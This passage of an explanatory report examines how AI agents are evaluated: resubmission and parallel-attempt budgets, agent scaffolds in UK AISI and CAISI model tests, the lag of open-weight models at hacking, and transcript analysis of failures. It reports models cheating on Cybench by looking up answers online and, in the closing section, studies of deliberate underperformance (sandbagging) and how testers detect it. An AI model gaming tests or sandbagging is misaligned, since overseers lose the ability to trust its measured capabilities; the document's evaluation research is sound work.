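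McFadyen and colleagues, who tested large token budgets, also measured the effect of letting an agent submit more than one answer, up to 999 in a single attempt. After an unsuccessful answer, the agent received a message with the option to refine it or try a substantially different approach. In half of the attempts, the agent also received oracle feedback, which on HealthBench was the number of points earned. In the other half, it learned only that the system had saved its answer.

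To keep an agent from submitting the same answer hundreds of times, a separate model compared the submissions whenever the agent made three or more in a row without using another tool. If the submissions all meant the same thing, the attempt ended.

The table shows how much success rose between the first submission and the best level reached. For HealthBench, which has no single correct answer, success means a score above the median of 0.38. The last column shows how many submissions it took to reach 90% of that gain.

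| Benchmark | Average gain in points | Without feedback | With feedback | Submissions needed (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |

On HLE, about 24% of first submissions were correct. Further submissions raised the success rate to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. Feedback also had a significant effect on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, an agent can often run its work and see the result, which may partly replace a tester's feedback.

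Feedback didn't help agents reach a correct answer in fewer submissions. On HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, successful attempts took slightly more submissions on average with feedback than without. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that feedback helps by keeping agents searching, because an agent that knows its answer is wrong has a reason to look for another.

Most agents stopped producing new answers before they used up their tokens. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the agent repeated itself. On TerminalBench, about a third used up the token budget. Some results may therefore have stayed flat at large budgets because agents never used the extra tokens. The rule against repetition relies on a model to compare answers, and that model may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

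On HealthBench, resubmission added 14 points, but a 600-fold increase in the token budget added almost nothing. This is partly because three submissions produced nearly all of the gain, and three short pieces of medical advice can fit within the usual 16,000 tokens.

A published score is hard to interpret unless readers know how many submissions the agent could make. Of the 61 descriptions of benchmark tests that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 28 didn't give this number, and most of the others reported allowing only one. On HLE, allowing many submissions with feedback roughly doubled the score compared with allowing one.

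### One long run or ten short ones

When an agent resubmits, it is still in the same attempt and can build on its earlier work. As AISI explained in July 2026, a tester can also divide the same amount of computing among several shorter attempts that start afresh. One long attempt gives the agent time to explore and correct its mistakes, while several shorter ones give it more chances to start with a good approach.

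On HLE, the models solved an average of 41.7% of the questions with one attempt that could use the full budget of 5 million tokens. With the same budget split into ten attempts of 500,000 tokens each, they solved 60.6% at least once, a gain of 18.9 points. If all the questions had been equally hard, ten independent attempts with a 41.7% chance each would have solved 99.5% of them (1 − 0.583¹⁰). The real figure is much lower because many questions were too hard for the models in every attempt.

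On FrontierMath, splitting 10 million tokens across ten attempts barely improved the results. One attempt with all 10 million tokens solved 62.5% of the problems, and ten attempts with 1 million each solved 65.3%. The gain of 2.8 points is equal to a third of one problem. A single attempt with 1 million tokens solved only about 51%, so shortening the attempt lowered the score by roughly 12 points, and making ten attempts raised it by about 14.

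| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Gain in points | Total budget at which ten attempts become better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | about 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |

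The last column explains much of the difference. An agent can answer a medical or academic question in a few thousand tokens, so a tenth of the budget is still enough for a proper attempt. To repair a software project, it must read the code and test its changes. If the total budget is small, ten short attempts may all stop before the agent has done anything useful.

Newer models generally gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. They make better use of one long attempt, so they lose more when a tester splits it into shorter ones. They also succeed more consistently, which leaves less room for extra attempts to help. A model that already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench.

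The trend for resubmission was less clear. Newer models gained less from it on HLE and TerminalBench, where they solved more tasks with their first answer, but somewhat more on HealthBench. All these trends are based on six models, but they suggest that counting the best of many attempts usually helps older models more, which makes progress between generations look smaller.

### Who recognises the right answer?

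All these gains count any correct submission as a success, even if the agent also submitted a dozen wrong ones. This is reasonable when someone can check the answers. A programmer can run the code, and an attacker can see whether an exploit has opened a server. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic for tasks like these and for formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. For example, a patient who receives ten different pieces of medical advice has no marking guide for choosing the best.

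The gain on HLE is also hard to apply outside a test, because a researcher who didn't already know the answer wouldn't know which guess to believe. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions so that agents couldn't try each option, but a model may still be able to narrow the answer to a short list. If it has 20 equally likely candidates, 13 different guesses will include the right one 65% of the time.

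To test how much the generous scoring mattered, McFadyen and colleagues rescored the attempts made without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission, which is closer to ordinary use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models kept a correct solution once they found it, so counting only the last submission did not lower the result. Counting only the first must have lowered it, because later submissions added 12.7 points. The main findings about serial and parallel attempts held under all three scoring rules.

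Counting the best of many answers also raises the score when the grader wrongly accepts one of them. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warned in 2024 that testers who report the best result must make sure the answers really improved. On HLE, mistakes by the grading model can't explain the gains. Two stronger models regraded a sample, and by the verdicts they agreed on, the original grader had wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers. At that rate, grading errors would add at most half a percentage point over ten attempts.

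The 28-point gain from parallel attempts on HealthBench is more doubtful, because part of it probably comes from errors by the grader. On answers where the two stronger graders roughly agreed, the original grader's scores differed from theirs with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they were about as often too high as too low. They would cancel out in an average, but choosing the best of ten scores favours errors that are too high. For example, if an answer deserves 0.20, needs more than 0.38 to pass, and the errors follow a normal distribution, it passes through grader error about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers passes about 92% of the time. The real effect is smaller than in this example because the errors tended to cluster on the same questions.

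A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that another model can sometimes choose the best answer and recover much of the performance lost under the stricter scoring. Where this works, a user who can't check the answers could still benefit from repeated attempts.

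## How were agents set up in tests of particular models, and were the comparisons fair?

In most published tests of named models, the British and American institutes either described one simple agent used for every model or didn't describe an agent. They described tuning the agent to the model under test only in 2024. The table covers mainly the hacking tests.

| Date, tester and model | Agent | Limit and attempts per task | Tuning and special conditions | Main caveat |
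|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI: upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ReAct with bash, Python, file tools and a decompiler | Fixed number of messages; 10 attempts | Tuned to two versions of Sonnet | Short access; users would find better techniques |
| December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI: o1 | The same, with error recovery | 100 messages in the US test; 10 attempts | Prompts and error handling adapted to o1 | Faulty tool calls; only one agent design |
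| September and December 2025, CAISI: DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking | Not in the published summaries | Not in the published summaries | Not in the published summaries | Summaries give mainly scores |
| April 2026, UK AISI: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | For the newer Mythos version, close to the set-up of McFadyen and colleagues | 100 million tokens and 10 attempts on a cyber range | Two versions of Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit |
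| May 2026, CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | ReAct agent built into Inspect | 1 million weighted tokens (500,000 on SWE-bench Verified) | Developer's recommended settings | Hacking score partly estimated |
| July 2026, UK AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not described | 2.5 million tokens and 5 attempts; 100 million and 10 on a range | No tuning; repeated attempts after refusals | Probably a slight underestimate |
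| July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 | Not described | 100 million tokens and 10 attempts on a range | US models ran with system safeguards off | Overall score rests on one benchmark |
| December 2026, UK AISI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Worked unaided | Median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra | Safeguards off; extra starting access by mistake | No active defenders |

The token limits aren't comparable between institutes, because CAISI weights its token counts and UK AISI counts every token.

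### The joint tests of 2024

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had only a short time to test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Staff first ran a development set, looked for problems that were limiting the model's performance, and adjusted the prompts and environments. On tasks where a real user could easily check the result, the agent could keep trying until it succeeded or ran out of time.

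The testers had "particularly optimized" the agent for the new Sonnet and its predecessor, and they also used it to run OpenAI's models. This is a cautious way to test whether a new model is more dangerous than those already on sale. If the new model does no better even with an agent that suits it, it probably adds little risk, but if it does better, part of its lead may come from the agent.

On Cybench, the new Sonnet solved 32.5% of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts, and the best older model solved 35%. That older model was probably OpenAI's o1-preview, which also scored 35% a month later. If so, the new Sonnet scored lower than o1-preview even though the agent suited Sonnet better. On UK AISI's 29 easiest hacking tasks, the new Sonnet solved 90%, the old one 82% and GPT-4o 52%. The comparison between the two Sonnets is fair because the testers had tuned the agent to both, but that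 tuning may account for some of the new Sonnet's 38-point lead over GPT-4o.

The next model that US AISI and UK AISI tested, an early version of OpenAI's o1, had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Problems remained after the first full run, so staff reduced them using the development set and ran everything again. Without these changes, o1's hacking score would have depended partly on how often it made formatting mistakes.

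Some faults may have remained after the repairs. In the Bugged Tools tasks, the agent must use outside tools that may be broken and still give a correct answer. o1 succeeded in 24% of its attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%, although o1 beat o1-preview on all three levels of GAIA. The trouble with tool calls could explain o1's lower score on Bugged Tools, but the testers did not trace the cause. They wrote that a version of o1 better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests.

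On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the tasks, compared with 35% for the best older model. Each attempt could last 100 messages, with one tool call per message. In the first few messages, o1 solved no more tasks than the best of the other models, but it kept solving more after the others had levelled off. With a much lower message limit, the testers might have seen no lead for o1.

US AISI also designed one of its tools to stop agents from giving up early. In tasks where agents improved a machine-learning model, the tool for submitting an answer returned an error until the agent had used at least 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool time. After that, it encouraged the agent to keep working, and the agent had to call a separate tool to leave.

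Both joint tests measured the effect of tools directly, unlike UK AISI's later work on plasmid design. US AISI tested the models on questions about DNA and protein sequences, with and without a Python interpreter that had biology software installed. The tools significantly improved the new Sonnet's score, to slightly above that of human experts, and brought o1's score close to the experts'. On 33 questions about cloning DNA, the tools had no clear effect on Sonnet's score and a marginal effect on o1's. But when US AISI took o1's most frequent answer from 20 attempts with tools, o1 matched the experts on cloning too.

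UK AISI said it couldn't assess the upper limit of o1's abilities because it had tried only one agent design and had not specialised it further for the hacking tasks. The published error margins show how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks, but not how much it might change with a different agent.

Scores also changed when the institutes tested the same model twice. The upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of UK AISI's second-easiest group of hacking tasks in November and 46% in December. The group had 14 tasks the first time and 13 the second, which fits it solving five tasks and then six. For o1, the December report gives both 46% and 36%, but only 46% is possible with 13 tasks.

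### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations had a different purpose from the joint tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In hacking and software engineering, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

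In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The size of its lag depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40.0% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| CVE-Bench | 50.5% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.2% | 54.8% | 66.7% | 63.0% |

Kimi was 7 points behind Opus 4 on Cybench and 16 behind on CVE-Bench. In CAISI's Cybench tests, GPT-5 had three passes that used answers it looked up online. Those passes are worth at most 7.5 points, so they can't explain its lead of more than 33 points.

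In May 2026, CAISI published a more detailed account of its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and run. CAISI used the same ReAct agent and the same weighted token budgets for every model. It ran DeepSeek V4 with the developer's recommended settings, which included keeping the model's internal reasoning. It also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that favored American models.

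CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results showed the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek used different benchmarks, which probably explains most of the difference. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a set of difficult science questions (90% against 91%) and beat it on three sets of mathematics problems. It was well behind on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported: abstract puzzles (46% against 63%), translating programs between languages (44% against 60%) and capture-the-flag tasks (32% against 46%). CAISI ran only some of the capture-the-flag tasks with DeepSeek V4 and estimated its results on the rest statistically.

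CAISI checked that DeepSeek V4 was running properly by reproducing the developer's score on the science questions. This can reveal faulty settings, but those questions don't require an agent, so a model could pass the check and still make mistakes with CAISI's tool calls or lose track of a long task.

### The cyber ranges

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Later that month, the institute tested GPT-5.5, which it describes as the second model to solve one of its multi-step attack simulations.

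Anthropic supplied two versions of Mythos Preview. The first finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as did GPT-5.5, and the second finished it in six of ten. The second version's lead could be chance, because if two models each made ten attempts with a 45% chance of finishing, their totals would differ by at least three about 26% of the time.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gives results for Moonshot AI's next major model, Kimi K3, on the same range. In ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once. The most capable American models reached 28.5 steps on average, but the assessment does not name them.

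The institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot had made it available. Its overall hacking score therefore comes from ExploitBench alone, a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, while the other models' overall scores come from a wider range of tasks. Kimi K3 might have ranked higher or lower on other tasks, because strong models rank differently on different benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on capture-the-flag tasks by 71% to 66%.

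The institutes ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is fair for comparing skill, because refusals would otherwise lower the American scores. But ordinary users can't switch these safeguards off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an attacker without special access, the practical gap between the American models and Kimi K3 would be smaller than these scores suggest.

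GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's hardest range in December 2026, but an error in the set-up had given them extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, though UK AISI had hardened it and had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research to get through.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this range. If it had the same extra access, the comparison between the models is fair, though all the scores may be too high. If it didn't, the mistake could explain part of the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, about twice the $85 cost of a full run on The Last Ones with Opus 4.6.

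### One agent for all, or one for each?

A shared agent ensures that no model scores higher just because a more skilled engineer worked on its agent. CAISI said it controlled the scaffold and budget to make results comparable. A shared agent also makes a test easier to repeat and to extend to new models. If testers instead tailor an agent to each model, and spend three weeks on one and three days on another, the scores partly reflect that difference in effort. Even equal time might not be fair, because testers know some companies' models better than others.

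However, a shared agent can put some models at a disadvantage. The standard agent did not work properly with o1 until the testers fixed it, and the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3 discarded reasoning that OpenAI's models needed. US AISI and UK AISI defended their adjustments by arguing that real users have time to learn how to get the best from a model. A serious attacker would make such adjustments too.

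In practice, testers often mix the two approaches. For the mathematics problems in its GLM-5.2 test, CAISI used an instruction on how to format answers from the model's developer, Z.ai. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on these problems match those it published in May to the nearest percentage point, so it probably reused the old results and gave the instruction only to GLM-5.2. This has little effect on the hacking comparison, but it shows that a single formatting instruction can tailor a shared test to one model.

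As a compromise, McFadyen and colleagues propose comparing models under the same rules and at the same budgets, over a wide range of budgets. A reader can then see whether one model leads throughout or only at larger budgets, as o1 did on Cybench when allowed more messages. This avoids choosing a single arbitrary limit, but the agent scaffold may still suit some models badly. McFadyen and colleagues used only one ReAct scaffold, and they acknowledge that comparable conditions don't guarantee full elicitation.

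Testers also have to decide whether to give each model the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. Running an agent for 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could buy 71 with DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had a 5% chance of completing an attack, 71 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁷¹). Equal token limits are useful for comparing how models work, but equal spending is closer to the choice an attacker faces.

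### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between open and closed models is a good test of this dispute, because governments use it to estimate how long defenders have to prepare. Developers can monitor and block users of closed models. They can't do this once people have downloaded an open-weight model, and those people can also remove its safeguards.

UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The estimated gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

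The lag was longer on the range called The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier in hacking. DeepSeek's lag on this range is therefore more than seven months. The headline estimate leaves this out. UK AISI considered the range weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had far fewer ranges than short tasks.

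Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the same range, between the 16 that UK AISI reported in April for Opus 4.6 and the 22 it reported for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 came out about five months before Kimi K3, and Mythos Preview about three months before. If the conditions were the same, Kimi K3's lag was three to five months, even though it was far behind the best models of July.

#### Would a larger budget change the lag?

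UK AISI tested whether a higher token limit would change the lag between open and closed models on the short tasks. It raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models. The lag could easily have changed, since newer models usually gain more from extra tokens. Because GLM-5.2 still matched Opus 4.6, it must have gained roughly as much from the higher limit.

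The check is fairly coarse because the closed models came out weeks or months apart, so an open model could do somewhat better or worse and still match the same closed model. On the range, the largest budget UK AISI reported was 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 had stalled by that point, so more tokens alone would probably not have helped it much.

Budgets also matter in tests outside government. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 on ten simulated break-ins with 5 million and 25 million tokens. DeepSeek was weaker on its own, but it approached the problems differently, so the two models together could do more than either alone. An attacker can combine models, and testing each one separately does not measure this gain.

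#### Would a different scaffold change it?

UK AISI didn't report a check with a second scaffold. It wrote that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it hadn't tailored its elicitation to them, but it published no measurement of the effect, so "slightly" is a judgement. It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled on the range because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. A better scaffold is more likely to help with the second problem.

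CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 allow a rough estimate of how much a better scaffold could matter. CAISI gives each model a single ability score, fitted so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4, so the top American score rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 58 points a month.

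If a tailored agent raised DeepSeek V4's success rate from 32% to 42%, a gain similar to the one UK AISI got from two weeks of work on its own hacking agent, the odds of success would rise by a factor of 1.54. That would add 75 points (400 × log₁₀(1.54)). DeepSeek V4's overall lag would shrink by about 1.3 months if the odds rose equally in every field, and by less if only the hacking scores improved, because hacking is one of five fields in the index.

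To match Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 would need another 199 points, or 3.1 times the odds of success, which is equivalent to raising a success rate from 32% to 60%. That gain of 28 percentage points is much larger than the usual benefit of improving a competent agent, so the choice of scaffold is unlikely to explain the difference between CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's. Still, the 1.3 months is more than twice CAISI's published error margin for DeepSeek V4, which is 28 points, or about half a month.

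This estimate assumes that only the open model gets a better agent. If the testers also tailored an agent to each closed model and all the models gained equally, the lag would hardly change. To find out whether tailoring helps one model more than another, the testers would need to run at least one open and one closed model in both a shared and a tailored agent, at the same budgets, and compare the gains.

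CAISI and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking, and their agreement is somewhat reassuring because they used partly different tasks. But if both used simple agents that suited GLM-5.2 badly, both could have underestimated it.

Newer results may have overtaken these estimates. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise, and initially gave access only to selected security partners.

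These scores would imply a much shorter lag than the institutes found in July, but they come from GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. If Z.ai tested the public versions of the American models, safeguards may have lowered those models' scores. DeepSeek V4 lagged by two months according to its developer's figures and by eight according to CAISI's, so GLM-5.3 may also look weaker in an independent test.

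## How did testers check whether a failure was the model's own?

When two open models stalled on UK AISI's simulated company network, the institute couldn't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, notes that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. To find out why, testers read the transcript, the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one attempt.

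| Cause of failure | Typical sign in the transcript |
|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The agent keeps working but misunderstands the problem |
| Refusal | The model apologises and declines, or a warning from the developer appears |
| Faulty tool | A command is missing, hangs or returns only part of its output |
| Bug in the task | A necessary file is missing, or the scoring program rejects a correct answer |
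| Early surrender | The agent declares the task impossible with most of its tokens left |

Only a lack of skill shows a limit on what the model can do. The other causes make a capability score too low.

### Spurious and real failures

In its 2024 guidelines for testers, METR called a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples include bugs, refusals, and a habit of submitting answers unchecked when there are plenty of tokens left. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, for example because the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR advised testers to fix spurious failures even when they appear in the final test. It advised them to try to remove real failures while tuning the agent, but to count any that appear in the final test towards the score.

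METR also described tradeoffs, in which a fix for one task causes problems on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less may lead to more mistakes on other tasks. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

Failures in which the agent gives up early are especially hard to classify. METR counted them as spurious if the agent had plenty of tokens left, but an agent may also stop because it has no ideas left. In the international testing exercise, a chain-of-thought prompt made Model F give up less often, but it did not solve more tasks. Model F therefore probably gave up because it was already stuck and would have failed anyway.

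The score depends on how testers treat failures the model didn't cause. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed, 50 fail for ordinary reasons and 10 fail because a tool is broken. The raw success rate is 40%. If testers drop the 10 faulty runs, it rises to 44% (40 out of 90). If they fix the tool and rerun those 10 attempts, it could rise to at most 50%.

As with attempts that involved cheating, dropping the faulty runs gives the right success rate only if they were no harder than the rest. If the tool hangs mostly during long tasks, 44% is too high. METR allowed testers to fix the fault and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. If three of the 10 faulty runs pass when rerun, the rate is 43%. Counting all 10 as successes is cautious for a safety test, because fixing the tool could not have added more than 10 successes.

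### What 6,390 transcripts contained

UK AISI checked its own results in this way for nine models that two developers released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model tried each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The models ran in a ReAct agent with bash, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs and one for submitting the flag. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI called the developers A and B and numbered each one's models from oldest to newest.

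Each developer's newest model solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. To check whether these figures were sound, staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They then used software to measure transcript length and count the types of message and tool call. Finally, they searched for telltale phrases and had another model, GPT-4.1, label the messages in a smaller sample.

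The clearest problem was with model B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered this refusal in the tool for submitting flags, and the scaffold replied that the submission was incorrect. Across 710 attempts, B4 used that tool 60,000 times, or about 85 times per attempt.

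B5 was one of two models that solved 55% of the tasks, but its score may understate its ability. A standard refusal appeared in 10% of its transcripts, and a warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31%. A model can refuse once and then continue, so these percentages don't measure how many attempts B5 failed for these reasons.

Other models had trouble with the scaffold, which expected a tool call in every message. B1, B2 and B3 included one in fewer than 75% of their messages. Each time a model left one out, the scaffold sent a prompt to continue, which used tokens and cluttered the conversation. UK AISI thought changing the prompts might fix this.

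A1, B2 and B3 also tended to give up on hard tasks. As an attempt went on, they wrote longer messages and called fewer tools. When A1 gave up on one task, it began its message with "My dearest friend" and explained at length that it could not continue without certain program files. In a sample of unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 called the task unsolvable, asked for help or gave the user instructions in 20–60% of their messages. The newest models, A4 and B5, hardly ever did so in the same sample.

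Staff set A3 and A4 to high reasoning, but both models reasoned very little. The scaffold also removed each model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, as the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3 does. UK AISI didn't measure whether this lowered the hacking scores.

The institute also did not report repeating the attempts after fixing these problems, so the study shows how common the faults were, but not how many points they took off the score. UK AISI wrote that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate.

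The size of the loss depends on how the refusals are spread across the tasks. Suppose a model would solve a task in 20% of its attempts. If it refuses a random 30% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 89% to 78%. But if it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it scores zero on those tasks no matter how many attempts it gets.

The institute advised other testers to look for evidence against their own results, use several methods, and publish these checks with the scores.

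### How reliable are automated readers?

Testers increasingly use language models to read transcripts, because a large test produces far more text than people can read. UK AISI paid about £30 to have a model check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 for each kind of statement, or somewhat less because successful attempts are shorter. Staff checked only some of the model's labels by hand. They found that the model was more reliable when it received one message at a time instead of a whole transcript.

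In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work that it had built with Meridian Labs. The American institute helped shape some of the features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, explain how to use it. They come from both institutes, METR and several other organisations. They advise testers to:

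1. decide what they want to learn
2. collect and organise the transcripts
3. read some of them
4. choose specific signs to look for
5. build an automated scanner
6. compare its labels with human ones
7. use the results.

For example, testers looked for refusals in hacking tests with unexpectedly low scores. They found a few by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed refusals that were worded differently. UK AISI's earlier phrase searches may have missed some refusals for the same reason.

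Dubois and colleagues then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples labelled by a human, the model chose the right category 99% of the time. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher wrote all the labels. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the score to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved it.

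After this check, the researchers widened one category of refusal to include agents that give up on a task and claim it is unsolvable. With this wider category, a tester who treats every refusal as spurious would also dismiss failures where the model gave up because it lacked the skill.

Dubois and colleagues list several ways scanners go wrong. Some start doing the task instead of grading it, or describe events that aren't in the transcript. They can overlook details in the middle of long texts and may favour text written by similar models. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) compared three models as readers in Inspect Scout and found that the choice of model matters too.

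Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of normal transcripts and catches every true case. CAISI found a 0.3% rate of successful cheating on Cybench. At that rate, the scanner would flag 19 true cases and 64 false ones in 6,390 transcripts.

CAISI's tool for finding cheating reduces this risk by using several reviewer models. According to CAISI, each reviewer sees the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. It gives a justification, a confidence from 1 to 10, and the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can check the case quickly. The tool combines the reviewers' scores, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

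Automated readers can also find faults in the task itself. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends using them to check, for example, whether an agent could see the answer or pass by listing every possible answer.

#### Reading a run of 13 million tokens

Very long runs are harder to judge because the cause of a failure may lie far from where the failure appears. In October 2026, UK AISI released Transect, a tool for examining such runs that puts the agent's activities, token use and messages from people on one timeline, with links to the transcript. The paper *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the tool on an agent that had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent used Claude Opus 4.7, started 79 helper agents and generated 13 million tokens.

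Opus 4.7 also served as the reader. It labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave the same label every time in about 82% of cases. This measures consistency but not accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake five times. To measure accuracy, the testers would have needed labels from human experts. Because the same model was both agent and reader, the labels could also be affected by the bias towards similar models that Dubois and colleagues describe.

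Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. The agent and its helpers used about 2.2 million tokens on engineering unrelated to the research, much of it on permissions and on learning what the environment allowed. This may be because the agent tended toward routine work, the scaffold supported research poorly, or the transcript left out some of the agent's thinking. The reader could also have missed hypotheses, since it gave each output only one main label.

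Pilditch and colleagues write that Transect can't separate these explanations by itself. Testers would have to change the permissions, tools or instructions, run the agent again and compare the results. In shorter tests too, a transcript can suggest that a broken tool caused a failure, but the best evidence comes from repairing the tool and running the agent again.

### Could a model be holding back?

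A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, would be harder to catch than one that refuses, because its failures could look like genuine mistakes. UK AISI ran an exercise with the research organisation FAR.AI to find out whether testers would notice sandbagging. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (December 2025) summarises the results for ten detection methods.

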